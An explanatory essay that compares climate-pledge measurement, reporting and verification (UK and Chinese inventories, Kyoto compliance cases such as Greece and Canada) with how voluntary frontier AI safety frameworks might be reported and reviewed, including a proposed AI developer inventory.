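# Climate-style reporting and review for voluntary frontier AI safety commitments

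## How climate pledges are checked and what AI companies have promised

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each government chooses its own target for greenhouse gas emissions and reports its progress, and outside experts examine the report. Since 2023, some companies that develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) have made promises that work in a similar way. Each company decides which model abilities it would regard as dangerous and publishes what it will do if they appear. Outsiders often struggle to tell whether a company has kept its word, and several writers have proposed that AI governance borrow from three decades of climate practice.

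### One pledge, measured, reported and verified

Climate officials call the checking of pledges MRV, short for measurement (or monitoring), reporting and verification. The term entered climate policy through the 2007 Bali Action Plan, according to *MRV 101* (Singh, Finnegan and Levin, 2016), an introductory guide from the World Resources Institute. Governments use MRV for emissions, for the policies meant to reduce them, and for the money and technical help that richer countries give to poorer ones. In each case someone measures or estimates a quantity, compiles the results in a standard format, and submits them to a periodic review of their completeness and reliability.

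A national pledge under the Paris Agreement is officially called a "nationally determined contribution", or NDC. For example, in *The UK's 2030 Nationally Determined Contribution* (2022), the UK Government promised to cut emissions across the whole economy to at least 68% below 1990 levels by 2030.

The first step in checking a climate pledge is to measure the country's emissions. Most emissions are never metered, so analysts usually estimate them by multiplying data on an activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by an emission factor, the amount of gas released per unit of that activity. The results go into an inventory, a standardized yearly account of the country's emissions and removals. The British inventory covers seven gases or families of gases and converts them all into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, weighting each gas by how much it warms the planet over a century. The country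 emitted 817.1 million tonnes in the base year, which is 1990 for the main gases and 1995 for the fluorinated ones. A 68% cut would bring that down to 261.5 million tonnes. Emissions in 2022 were 407.8 million tonnes, 50.1% below the base year, so they had to fall by another 146.3 million tonnes by 2030.

Even here, the target in tonnes can change, because only the percentage is fixed. The government will recalculate base-year emissions with the inventory it submits in 2032, when the 2030 figure will also become available.

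Each country must submit a transparency report every two years. The UK Government submitted *UK's first Biennial Transparency Report* (2024) to the United Nations in December 2024, with a greenhouse gas inventory, a list of policies, emissions projections and an account of climate finance.

Nine experts then spent a week in London in May 2025 verifying the government's biennial transparency report, a step the climate system calls an expert review. The UN climate secretariat coordinated it. According to the UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report* (2025), the reviewers found the inventory incomplete in agriculture and waste, but found no fault with the indicator the government had chosen to track its pledge. They did not yet have enough data to sufficiently assess progress on the pledge, which covers 2021 to 2030.

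The government's own projections put emissions in 2030 at 335.2 million tonnes under existing policies and 328.5 million with additional ones, so even the better case would exceed the target by 67 million tonnes. But the Paris rules forbid reviewers to judge progress by projections unless a country has adopted one as its baseline, so the reviewers printed the numbers and left them out of their assessment. The Climate Change Committee, a domestic body that advises the British government, was freer to comment. It warned in its *2024 Progress Report* (2024) that the country was not on track for its 2030 target.

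### Accurate, kept, adequate

Was the British pledge "verified", then? The word is too loose to be of much use, because it can refer to any of three questions:

- Is the report accurate?
- Was the promise kept?
- Was the promise adequate?

The *Pocket Guide to Transparency under the UNFCCC* (van Asselt, Weikmans and Roberts, 2019) opens with much the same questions about whether countries are keeping their promises, whether the world is doing enough, and whether the information used to answer those questions is reliable.

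The experts in London spent most of their effort on accuracy and put off judging whether Britain was keeping its pledge. Their review did not cover whether a 68% cut is enough, given what it would take to limit warming. On that question, the pledge document contains only the government's own explanation of how the target fits the Paris temperature goal.

The answers can differ, since a government may accurately report that it missed its target, or meet a target so easy that meeting it changes nothing. But nobody can tell whether a government met an emissions target if its emissions figures are wrong. Outsiders can judge whether a pledge is adequate as soon as the government announces it, before there is any performance to report.

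### From reports to targets to pledges

Three treaties produced this system, each with a different emphasis. The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change relied on reports. It required every member country to report its emissions and policies regularly, with much heavier duties for developed countries, which had to submit emissions inventories every year. Experts have reviewed each of those inventories since 2003 for accuracy, completeness and comparability between countries, among other criteria, according to van Asselt and colleagues. Developing countries' national reports under the convention were not reviewed.

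The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets, but only for industrialized countries. Because missing a target now breached a treaty, reviewers could do something they couldn't under the convention. They could raise a "question of implementation" and, if the country failed to resolve it, refer the matter to a compliance committee. The protocol's weak point was participation, since the United States never ratified it and China had no obligation to cut emissions. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025), an essay on what AI summits might learn from climate negotiations, treats the American absence as the main reason Kyoto failed to cap global carbon emissions.

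Under the Paris Agreement, governments now set their own targets and submit a new pledge every five years. They are legally obliged to report but not to achieve the pledge, and the least developed countries and small island states have some latitude in reporting. Experts review the reports, and then governments question one another in a session. Van Deursen and Gupta (2024), in *Is Enhanced Transparency the "Backbone" of the Paris Agreement?*, explain that because the compliance system is weak, the hope is that published information will allow other governments and campaigners to put pressure on laggards. They are sceptical, because more disclosure has not reliably led to more accountability between states. Each country also picks its own base year and metrics, so even detailed reporting does not make one country's effort comparable with another's.

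### What a safety framework contains

The AI equivalent is the safety framework, in which a developer states which model capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later.

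A framework starts from threat models, which are plausible routes by which an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. The most common involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each route, the company sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards or a halt become necessary. It then tests its models against these thresholds. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it can give novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 could. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before such a model is released. At a higher threshold, "Critical", it requires them during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

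One main kind of safeguard restricts what users can get out of the model or who can use it. The other protects the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Many frameworks also contain conditions for halting if the safeguards are not ready when the model gains the capability.

In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), researchers compared twelve published frameworks and recorded which elements each one included.

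| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Provision for updating the framework | 12 |

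These counts treat weak and strong clauses the same, but they still show that every company promises some safeguards and reserves the right to revise the document, while a third name no conditions for stopping development. The low count for full-capability testing matters for accuracy because a developer that tests a model with poor prompts, or without the tools an attacker would use, may honestly report that the model is below a threshold it could cross.

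The best available count of companies with a framework is still METR's count of twelve, from December 2025. In METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the twenty Seoul signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine leading developers on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had frameworks, as they did in METR's count. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had none, and the institute urged Mistral to publish a full one.

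The number of companies with frameworks has changed less than what the frameworks contain. According to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its framework in February 2026, two more versions in April and another in May, and has since reached version 3.4. The experts who examined Britain's climate pledge could specify that they were assessing the text of September 2022. A reviewer of an AI company would also need to specify a version, and might find that the text had changed between a model's testing and its release. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own initiative when a model approaches a danger threshold. A company that has done this may still comply fully with its current framework, which is one reason to assess whether a promise was kept separately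 from whether it was adequate.

### Why people compare the two, and where the comparison strains

Climate pledges and AI safety commitments are compared because governments under the Paris Agreement and AI companies under their frameworks both write their own promises, supply most of the evidence about their own performance, and face little penalty for falling short. In Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, calls the Paris mix of voluntary commitments, regular updates and mutual pressure a useful model. She would add independent testing like that used in nuclear non-proliferation because, she argues, AI's output is hard to verify and political trust is low. *Towards A Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From The Paris Agreement* (2026) proposes a similar hybrid for states, because a binding global treaty may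 be out of reach.

Self-reporting is a problem in both fields because the party that writes the report has an interest in what it shows. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) said that developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to understate the risks of their systems. Vague promises make the problem worse, and the Future of Life Institute says that even the fuller frameworks leading developers have recently published sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority.

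Wildeford observes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that a company can withdraw from a voluntary commitment at any time, with few immediate consequences. He still defends such commitments as a first stage, because courts can use common industry practice as a standard of reasonable care and legislators can turn it into law. The climate analogy is weaker here, since governments can compel AI companies but no higher authority can compel a sovereign state that misses its climate target. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, shows that California, New York, Illinois and the European Union are all writing safety frameworks into law.

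*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that AI development also moves faster than climate policy and has more immediate competitive consequences. Perlo notes that a few countries control the most advanced computing resources, while every country produces emissions.

The most obvious difference is that climate reporting has a common unit and AI risk reporting does not. A tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent means the same thing for a British power station and a Brazilian cattle herd, and it lets analysts add methane to carbon dioxide. OpenAI measures biological risk by how much help a novice receives compared with the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale" from actors with low to medium resources. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a particular catastrophic scenario. Readers cannot rank these thresholds by strictness, let alone add a biological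 risk to a cyber risk.

Developers disagree about how much quantitative measures would help. xAI and Magic rely on benchmark scores, but these scores measure performance on a test, and how that relates to the chance of a catastrophe is uncertain. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science of risk assessment is young. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want measurable thresholds.

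Because climate pledges use a common unit, anyone with the British tables can subtract 261.5 from 407.8 and see how far the country had to go in 2022. There is no similar way to calculate how far an AI model is from a threshold defined as "meaningful" help to a novice. A common unit has not settled every argument about climate pledges, though, as van Deursen and Gupta's point about comparability shows.

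## National greenhouse gas inventories

Britain's figure for its 2022 greenhouse gas emissions, 407.8 million tonnes, is the sum of estimates for power stations, cars, cattle, landfills and other sources. Governments make these estimates under guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Under these guidelines, two countries that burn the same amount of coal can report different emissions, but an outsider can usually find out why.

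### From coal to carbon dioxide

For coal, multiplying activity data by an emission factor takes an extra step, because statisticians count coal in tonnes, while its carbon content tracks its energy more closely than its weight. The compiler first converts tonnes into energy, measured in terajoules (TJ), and then converts the energy into carbon dioxide:

emissions = fuel burned × energy per tonne × CO2 per unit of energy

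Garg, Kainou and Pulles (2006), in *2006 IPCC Guidelines for National Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, give default values for both conversions. For "other bituminous coal", which covers most bituminous coal not used for making coke, the defaults are 25.8 TJ per thousand tonnes and 94.6 tonnes of CO2 per TJ. One million tonnes of this coal therefore gives:

1,000 × 25.8 × 94.6 = 2,440,680 tonnes of CO2, or about 2.44 million tonnes

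The gas weighs more than the coal because each carbon atom combines with two oxygen atoms from the air, so a tonne of carbon becomes 44/12, or about 3.67, tonnes of CO2. The default also assumes that all the carbon burns.

Coal varies a great deal, mostly in its energy content. The 95% range for this type of coal is 19.9 to 30.5 TJ per thousand tonnes, which alone could put the emissions estimate anywhere from 1.88 to 2.89 million tonnes of CO2. The range for CO2 per TJ is much narrower, at 89.5 to 99.7 tonnes.

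A government can replace the defaults with measurements of its own coal. For its 2005 inventory, the Chinese government used 21.68 TJ per thousand tonnes of bituminous coal, 26.1 tonnes of carbon per TJ, and a 93% burn rate, according to Teng and Zhu (2015), in *Which estimation is more accurate?* With those values, the same million tonnes gives:

1,000 × 21.68 × 26.1 × 0.93 × 44/12 ≈ 1.93 million tonnes of CO2

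That is 21% less than the default result for the same amount of coal. Most of the difference comes from the lower energy content of Chinese coal, which contains a lot of ash, and the rest from carbon that never burns.

### Where compilers spend their effort

The IPCC sorts methods into three tiers. Tier 1 uses default factors, as in the first calculation above. Tier 2 uses the same formula with national factors, as in the second. Tier 3 uses detailed models or measurements from individual plants.

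A higher-tier method is not always worth the money. The amount of CO2 released by burning a fuel depends almost entirely on the fuel's carbon content, so Garg and colleagues consider continuous monitoring of chimneys generally too expensive to justify for CO2 alone. Methane and nitrous oxide emissions depend on how the furnace is designed and run, so detailed methods help more with those gases.

Compilers therefore concentrate on "key categories", the largest sources and sinks that together make up 95% of the total, plus those that contribute most to its change over time. They should obtain national data for these and may use defaults for the rest. In China's first transparency report, its Ministry of Ecology and Environment found that 48 sources made up 95% of the country's 2021 emissions, excluding land use. Coal burned for public electricity and heat alone made up 30.5%. The ministry had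 76 key categories after adding land use, the 2005 figures and the analysis of trends.

### Making the figures checkable

The IPCC expects every inventory to satisfy five quality principles:

- **Transparency:** outsiders can see the data and methods and could repeat the calculation.
- **Accuracy:** the estimates are "neither over nor underestimates so far as can be judged", as the GHG Institute quotes the guidance.
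- **Consistency:** compilers use the same methods and data sources for every year.
- **Comparability:** all countries use the same categories and formats.
- **Completeness:** the inventory covers every source, sink and gas, and compilers disclose what they left out.

Emissions figures are hard to make comparable. iGDP's *Behind the Data* (2024) compares foreign institutions' estimates of China's energy-related CO2 emissions in 2014 with the official inventory. The foreign estimates were 1.3% to 19.3% higher, mainly because the institutions accounted for emissions differently.

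Common tables deal with part of this problem. Each row is a source and each column a gas, and compilers add codes for the tier and the type of factor behind each estimate. Instead of leaving a gap, they must enter a code such as "NO", which means the activity does not occur in the country, or "NE", which means it may occur but nobody has estimated its emissions. The Chinese ministry entered "NE" for nitrous oxide from wetlands and listed other omissions, including burning coal dumps and nitrogen trifluoride, a gas used in electronics manufacturing. These emissions still count as zero in the national total, but readers know they are missing.

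Consistency requires governments to recalculate past years when methods improve, since a better measurement could otherwise look like a change in emissions. The Chinese ministry recalculated its inventory for 2005, the base year of the national pledge, with the methods and data sources it used for 2020 and 2021.

Compilers also state an uncertainty range. Without better information, they assume that national fossil fuel statistics are accurate to within 5%, and then combine the ranges for all sources. For 2021, the Chinese ministry calculated a range of −4.2% to +4.5%. On a net total of 12,999 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, that is at least 540 million tonnes in either direction, more than Britain emitted in 2022.

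Finally, compilers calculate CO2 emissions from fuel a second time, using supply data. They add up the fuel a country produced and imported, subtract exports and additions to stocks, and assume that the remaining carbon reached the air unless it ended up in products or ash. According to Teng and Zhu, the government has to explain any difference of more than 5% between the two results. Both calculations rely on official statistics, so this is a weaker check than measuring the atmosphere.

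### China's coal revisions of 2015

In 2015 China's National Bureau of Statistics raised its coal use figures for every year back to 2000. The 2012 figure rose almost 17%, from 3.53 to 4.12 billion tonnes, according to Space Daily's *China raises coal use figure by hundreds of millions of tonnes*. The news came weeks before governments met to negotiate the Paris Agreement.

Korsbakken, Peters and Andrew calculated the revision's effect on China's emissions figures in *Uncertainties around reductions in China's coal use and CO2 emissions*. The revision raised reported coal use in 2013 by 13.6%, measured by energy content. Together with small revisions to oil and gas, this raised the estimate of China's 2013 CO2 emissions by 925 million tonnes (11.2%) and the total for 2000 to 2013 by 7.6 billion tonnes.

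The new figures came from an economic census that in principle covered every industrial and service business in the country. Between censuses, the bureau had relied on reports from large companies and samples of smaller ones, so some revision was likely, but the government never explained why it was so large. EIA's *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015), from the US government's energy statistics agency, also notes the lack of a specific explanation.

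Outsiders had reason to doubt the coal statistics before the census. In the old statistics for 2012, the provinces' coal use added up to 24% more than the national figure, and supply exceeded reported consumption by 274 million tonnes. Korsbakken and colleagues found that both gaps almost disappeared for 2013 after the revision. The cross-checks had exposed an inconsistency but gave no way to determine which of the conflicting numbers was right.

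The stated uncertainty was much less useful. The revision to coal was more than twice the 5% uncertainty that compilers assume by default for fuel statistics. That range reasonably covers ordinary measurement error, but not the effect of missing a whole group of businesses. The error was also not random, since earlier censuses had led the bureau to raise its coal figures too, typically by 5% to 10%.

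Even the correction briefly made the record less consistent. The International Energy Agency's *Special data release with revisions for the People's Republic of China* covers only 2011 to 2013 because the agency had postponed revising earlier years until 2016. Its series therefore had a break between 2010 and 2011 that was caused by the statistical revision rather than a sudden increase in coal burning.

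A second dispute that year concerned the emission factor, and the proposed correction went in the opposite direction. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2015), in *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production*, used data from 4,243 coal mines and 602 coal samples. They concluded that the factors for Chinese coal were about 40% below the IPCC default and that the country's 2013 emissions were 14% below a leading international estimate.

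Teng and Zhu replied that the 40% figure was a mistake. The IPCC has no single default for coal, and Liu and colleagues had compared an average of all Chinese coal with the default for coking coal, the type with the most carbon per tonne. Both critics worked at institutes that help compile China's inventory, so they had a stake, but anyone can check the defaults in the IPCC's tables. The new factor was only about 8% lower than the average in the official 2005 inventory (0.491 tonnes of carbon per tonne of coal instead of 0.533). Teng and Zhu also objected to applying one factor to every year, because the mix of coal had changed. The share of lignite, which has little energy per tonne, doubled in Chinese production between 2005 and 2011.

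The argument was possible because both sides had published their factors. A dispute in 2026 went less well. China's pledge for 2030 includes a target for carbon intensity, the CO2 emitted per unit of economic output, and the government publishes a domestic version of this measure every year. The yearly figures implied a fall of 12.4% between 2020 and 2025. In March 2026 the government's new five-year plan put the fall at 17.7%, just short of the 18% target for that period.

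Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions*, calculated that the new figure lowers the implied growth in emissions over those years from 14% to 7%. The government appears to have started counting industrial processes such as cement making and stopped counting fossil fuels used as raw materials. Myllyvirta estimates that these changes still leave about 380 million tonnes unexplained.

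*China's new carbon-intensity measure has not changed its climate pledges*, a response by three energy specialists in Dialogue Earth, argues that progress on the 2030 pledge depends on the national inventory, which a domestic indicator cannot change, and that calculating emissions from intensity figures is unreliable. Both points are probably right. But the specialists also want more frequent and detailed data, and nobody can determine what happened to the missing tonnes until the government publishes its method.

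### Why land use and methane stay uncertain

Companies buy and sell coal, so there are records of how much they use. Nobody keeps similar records of the methane from rice paddies or cows, so compilers multiply the area of paddies or the number of animals by an emission factor, which depends on flooding, feed, temperature and much else. Methane from coal mines also varies from one seam to the next.

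The Chinese ministry estimated that the country emitted 59.5 million tonnes of methane in 2021, including 25 million from coal mining, 11.5 million from livestock digestion and 8.9 million from rice growing. Each tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, so an error of 1 million tonnes in the methane estimate changes the CO2-equivalent total by 28 million tonnes.

Land emissions are difficult to measure for a different reason, which is that forests and soils both absorb and release carbon. Compilers often estimate how much carbon a forest holds at two dates and subtract one figure from the other. Since the stock is much larger than the yearly change, a small percentage error in either figure can exceed the change itself. Weather, fire and regrowth also affect how much carbon land absorbs and releases, and their effects are hard to separate from those of human management. China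 reported that its land removed 729 million tonnes of CO2 in 2005 and 1,346 million in 2021, so the uncertainty affects a significant part of the country's net total.

### An inventory for an AI developer

An AI developer could also keep an inventory, a dated record of what it has built, how it tested each model and what went wrong. The OECD already has a common questionnaire for AI developers, but the answers are mostly prose. The table below lists what an inventory might contain, with a rough and a better method for each entry.

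| Entry | What the developer would report | Rough method | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Every model above an agreed size, including those used only in-house, with dates of first use and release | List of products | Internal register of training runs and uses |
| Training compute | Number of calculations used to train each model | Chips × time × peak speed × default utilization | Logs from each training run |
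| Tests | Each dangerous-capability test, with model version, date, tools and result | Public benchmark with standard prompts | Expert testing with full tools, or trials with human participants |
| Safeguards | Each safeguard, the models and users it covers, and its known failures | Written description | Failure rate under deliberate attack |
| Incidents | Serious misuse, security breaches and unintended model behavior, and how staff found them | Complaints and staff reports | Systematic monitoring of use |

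The list should include in-house models because some promises, such as OpenAI's for its "Critical" threshold, apply before release. A list of only released products would not show whether the company had kept those promises.

Training compute is the closest match to the coal example. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. With a default assumption of 40% of peak speed, the total is about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If the developer finds from its own logs that the chips achieved 30%, the total falls to 2.3 × 10²⁵. An outside evaluator could also compare the reported total with the chips the company owns or rents, much as compilers check coal use against supply. The check would be rough because companies also use chips to serve customers and run small experiments, but a large unexplained gap might point to an unlisted model.

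Several inventory rules would carry over with little change. A tier code beside each test result would show readers whether "below the threshold" came from a quick benchmark or from a serious attempt to draw out the model's abilities. Codes for gaps would also be useful and easy to add. If a safety report doesn't mention a cyber test, readers often can't tell whether the company skipped the test, considered it irrelevant or chose not to publish the result. Under inventory rules, the company would have to state which, although "not estimated" would still leave the risk unknown. Reviewers under the Kyoto Protocol could go further and replace a missing figure with a deliberately cautious one.

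Developers could state uncertainty too, but the range should usually extend further above the estimate than below it, because poor testing hides abilities far more often than it exaggerates them. The Chinese revisions also suggest that running the same test a hundred times, though it gives a precise average, won't reveal that the test was too weak.

The rule about key categories would take more work to adapt. Compilers identify these categories by ranking each source's share of a national total, but an AI inventory has no common unit and therefore no total. Developers would have to set priorities by judgment, for instance by testing most thoroughly the models closest to a capability threshold.

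Compute can be added up, but the total is a poor measure of risk. Better algorithms can produce an equally capable model with less compute, and a new safeguard can reduce risk without changing compute. Incident counts can also mislead, because a company that monitors its models more closely will probably find more problems. So an AI inventory could help an outsider check whether a company ran a promised test before a release, but not whether its overall risk had fallen by half since 2024.

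Recalculation would also be much harder for AI developers. Governments still use IPCC guidelines from 2006, and officials can apply a better emission factor to the coal China burned in 2005 even decades later. An AI benchmark can lose its value within a year or two, once the leading models score near the maximum or its questions leak into their training data. To recalculate, a developer would have to keep its old models usable and retest them with newer methods. This might show that an old model was more dangerous than its developer believed. A corrected figure for 2005 can still serve as the baseline for a 2030 climate target, but a corrected test result may arrive after millions of people have used the model or, if the developer published its weights, after anyone could have copied it.

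## Kyoto Protocol reviews that could lead to sanctions

Under the Kyoto Protocol, each industrialized country had a fixed allowance of emissions for 2008 to 2012, divided into units of one tonne. Countries that emitted less than their allowance could sell the spare units to countries that emitted more. If a country left a gap in its emissions inventory, reviewers could fill the gap with a deliberately high figure and count it against the country's allowance. If the country's reporting was bad enough, a committee could also bar it from emissions trading.

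### From a faulty report to a trading ban

Governments adopted the detailed Kyoto rules in 2005. A case went through up to eight steps:

1. Each government set up a national system, meaning the offices, staff and procedures that produce the inventory, and kept an archive of the underlying data.
2. By 15 April each year it submitted an inventory, with the newest figures covering emissions two years earlier.
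3. An international team of experts reviewed the inventory. They served in a personal capacity, and the same team could not review a country two years running.
4. Within 25 weeks of the deadline, the reviewers sent the government a list of problems. It had six weeks to respond or supply better estimates.
5. If a faulty or missing estimate remained, the reviewers had eight weeks to calculate an adjustment, a cautious replacement figure. The government then had four weeks to accept or reject it.
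6. If the government still had not fixed a problem that broke a mandatory rule and affected its commitments, the reviewers listed it as a "question of implementation".
7. The Enforcement Branch, a panel of ten people with legal experience, took up the question. The government could submit a written defence and ask for a hearing, normally in public.
8. If the branch found a breach of the reporting rules, it declared the country non-compliant and demanded a repair plan within three months. If the breach concerned a condition for trading, it also suspended the country from the carbon markets.

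The Enforcement Branch was one half of the Compliance Committee. The other half, the Facilitative Branch, gave advice and early warnings. If the Enforcement Branch couldn't reach consensus, it needed a three-quarters majority that included most members from industrialized countries and most members from other countries, so neither group could outvote the other.

A country that missed its emissions target faced a separate penalty. For every excess tonne, it would lose 1.3 tonnes from its allowance in the next period. It would also have to submit an action plan and could not sell units until the branch reinstated its right to do so.

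### How reviewers set the cautious margin

To calculate an adjustment, reviewers first made an ordinary estimate, preferably with the IPCC's default method. If that was impossible, they could extrapolate from the country's earlier figures or use averages from similar countries. They then multiplied the result by a "conservativeness factor", which depended on how uncertain that kind of estimate usually is:

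| Uncertainty of the estimate | Factor for a year in the target period | Factor for the base year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 10% to 30% | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| 30% to 50% | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 50% to 100% | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| Over 100% | 1.37 | 0.73 |

The factors in the middle column come from the 75th percentile of the uncertainty range, so the true figure had roughly a one in four chance of being higher. The base-year factors are below 1 because a country's allowance was a percentage of its base-year emissions, so an inflated base year would have given it more units.

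Suppose a government reported nothing for methane from coal mines in 2008, and the reviewers estimated it at 1 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Because this source is in the most uncertain group, they would count 1.37 million tonnes. If the mines really emitted 1 million tonnes, the government could recover 370,000 tonnes of its allowance by supplying proper data as late as its inventory for 2012, provided the reviewers accepted the new estimate. However, an adjustment to the base year became permanent once the allowance was fixed.

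The incentive was weaker for a government with high emissions to hide. If the mines really emitted 2 million tonnes, accepting the adjustment would have added less to the country's recorded emissions than reporting the truth. Reviewers could choose a higher figure if they thought the standard one was too low, but they first needed a reason to suspect that it was.

### Greece loses its trading rights

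Greece was the first country the branch suspended. In the first half of 2007, the Greek environment ministry took over the technical work on the inventory from a contractor. The inventory due on 15 April that year arrived on 23 November. According to UNFCCC's *Final Decision* (2008), the reviewers could not tell who was responsible for what, whether the contractor had passed on its knowledge, or whether the new staff were competent, because the reviewers had no chance to meet them.

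The reviewers' question of implementation reached the climate secretariat on 28 December 2007. The branch held a hearing on 4 and 5 March 2008 and issued a preliminary finding of non-compliance on 6 March. By then the ministry had given part of the work to another contractor, and this change raised the same doubts. Greece submitted its next inventory by the 15 April deadline, but the branch decided that one punctual report did not prove the system worked. On 17 April it confirmed the finding by eight votes to one and suspended Greece from the carbon markets. Reuters' *Greece suspended from UN Kyoto carbon trading* called the punishment unprecedented.

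The ministry then repaired the system. It named substitutes to cover staff turnover, set up its own archive and kept its staff involved throughout the new contractor's five-year contract. On 7 October, the branch asked for a better repair plan. Reviewers visited Greece and reported on 17 October that the system was fully operational, and Greece submitted the new plan on 27 October. The branch restored its trading rights on 13 November, after almost seven months. The branch noted in UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008) that the 2008 inventory was considerably better than earlier ones.

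Greece lost its trading rights because it could not show that it had a reliable way of measuring its emissions. The case did not require proof that Greece had understated them.

### The later cases

The UNFCCC lists twelve cases involving eleven countries. Its *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2012) traces several of them from finding to reinstatement, and the Climate Litigation Database summarizes the grounds for others. The table covers the cases after Greece's, except those of Canada and Bulgaria.

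| Country | Problem | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Croatia | Added 3.5 million tonnes to its base year | Suspended November 2009 to February 2012 |
| Romania | Faulty national system | Suspended August 2011 to July 2012 |
| Ukraine | Faulty national system | Suspended October 2011 to March 2012 |
| Lithuania | Faulty national system | Suspended December 2011 to October 2012 |
| Slovakia | National system partly impaired; disputed adjustments | Found non-compliant in August 2012 but not suspended |
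| Ukraine (second case) | No final report showing that it had met its commitments | Opened in 2016, resolved in 2017 |
| Monaco | Long delays in inventory reports | Found non-compliant in August 2018 |
| Kazakhstan | Problems with reporting, its unit registry and emissions estimates | Case over its 2017 report |
| Liechtenstein | Did not use its units to cover its emissions | Found non-compliant in February 2025, resolved in September 2025 |

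Canada's case, opened in 2008, concerned accounting rules. The branch also handled Bulgaria's case in 2010 and 2011. At least eight of the twelve cases, including Greece's, were about national systems or reports. Croatia's was about the size of its allowance, and Croatia was reinstated after it accepted the reviewers' calculation.

Slovakia's case shows why reviewers needed a higher body that could overrule them. Slovakia disputed two of the reviewers' adjustments to its emissions estimates. The enforcement branch rejected the one for road transport but applied the one for fluorinated gases.

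Only Liechtenstein's case was directly about a target, and it was mostly an administrative failure. The government held enough units to cover its emissions from 2013 to 2020 but missed the deadline for retiring them (permanently removing them from circulation to show compliance). UNFCCC's *Final Decision* (2025) therefore applied the 1.3 penalty to the country's allowance for the "subsequent commitment period", although governments have never agreed on such a period. Liechtenstein retired 1,558,777 units on 9 September 2025, and the branch closed the case later that month, according to UNFCCC's *Decision on resolution of the question of implementation with respect to Liechtenstein* (2025).

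### Canada leaves before the count

Canada's target for 2008 to 2012 was to keep emissions 6% below their base-year level, but it was projected to emit 21% above that level. It would then have exceeded its target by 27% of base-year emissions in each of the five years. The penalty, which multiplied the total excess by 1.3, would have been about one and three-quarter years' worth of base-year emissions.

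On 12 December 2011 Peter Kent, Canada's environment minister, announced that the country was withdrawing from the Kyoto Protocol. *Canada Formally Abandons Kyoto Protocol on Climate Change* (Curry and McCarthy, 2011) reports his estimate that buying carbon credits abroad to make up the shortfall would have cost about $14 billion. China Daily (2011) described this sum as penalties, but the Kyoto rules contain no fines.

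Canada's withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, just before the target period ended. In February 2012 the Facilitative Branch had offered to discuss Canada's likely breach. Canada's chief negotiator replied in April that there was "little value" in such a discussion, because Canada would no longer be a member when the committee assessed compliance. The branch published the letters and closed the matter.

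The threat of a penalty was probably not Canada's only reason for leaving. IISD (2011), which reports on environmental negotiations, quotes Kent as saying that the government had made clear since 2006 that it would not implement the protocol. He also objected that the treaty did not require the United States or China to cut emissions. Still, Canada had one of the largest shortfalls and could legally leave before anyone applied the sanction.

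Suspension also put little pressure on a country in Canada's position. The ban for missing a target covered only sales, and a country far over its allowance has nothing to sell. The deduction mattered only to a country that planned to accept another target. Romania and Ukraine probably had more to gain from selling units, and so a better reason to repair their systems, because emissions in their region had fallen sharply with the economic changes after 1990.

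### Whether the reviews improved inventories

*Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?* (Pulles, 2016) found that the reviews hardly changed the emissions totals. Pulles, a lead reviewer, surveyed reviewers and secretariat staff and estimated that they spent about 4,000 working days a year on roughly 40 countries. He also compared successive estimates of each country's 2008 emissions. Excluding land use, most changes for the main sectors were under 3%, increases were about as common as decreases, and the changes generally stayed within the stated uncertainty.

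Pulles thought the reviews had made inventories more transparent and complete, strengthened confidence in them and deterred cheating. But he called the process a sledgehammer used to crack a nut, and proposed that reviewers ignore any issue that would change a total by less than a third or a half of its uncertainty range.

Others were more positive. Experts consulted by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, considered the reviews rigorous and the feedback useful, but also saw limitations. *Designing the Enhanced Transparency Framework, Part 2* (Dagnet, van Asselt and colleagues, 2017) found that many parts of the process had worked well but criticized unclear guidance, inefficiency and delays.

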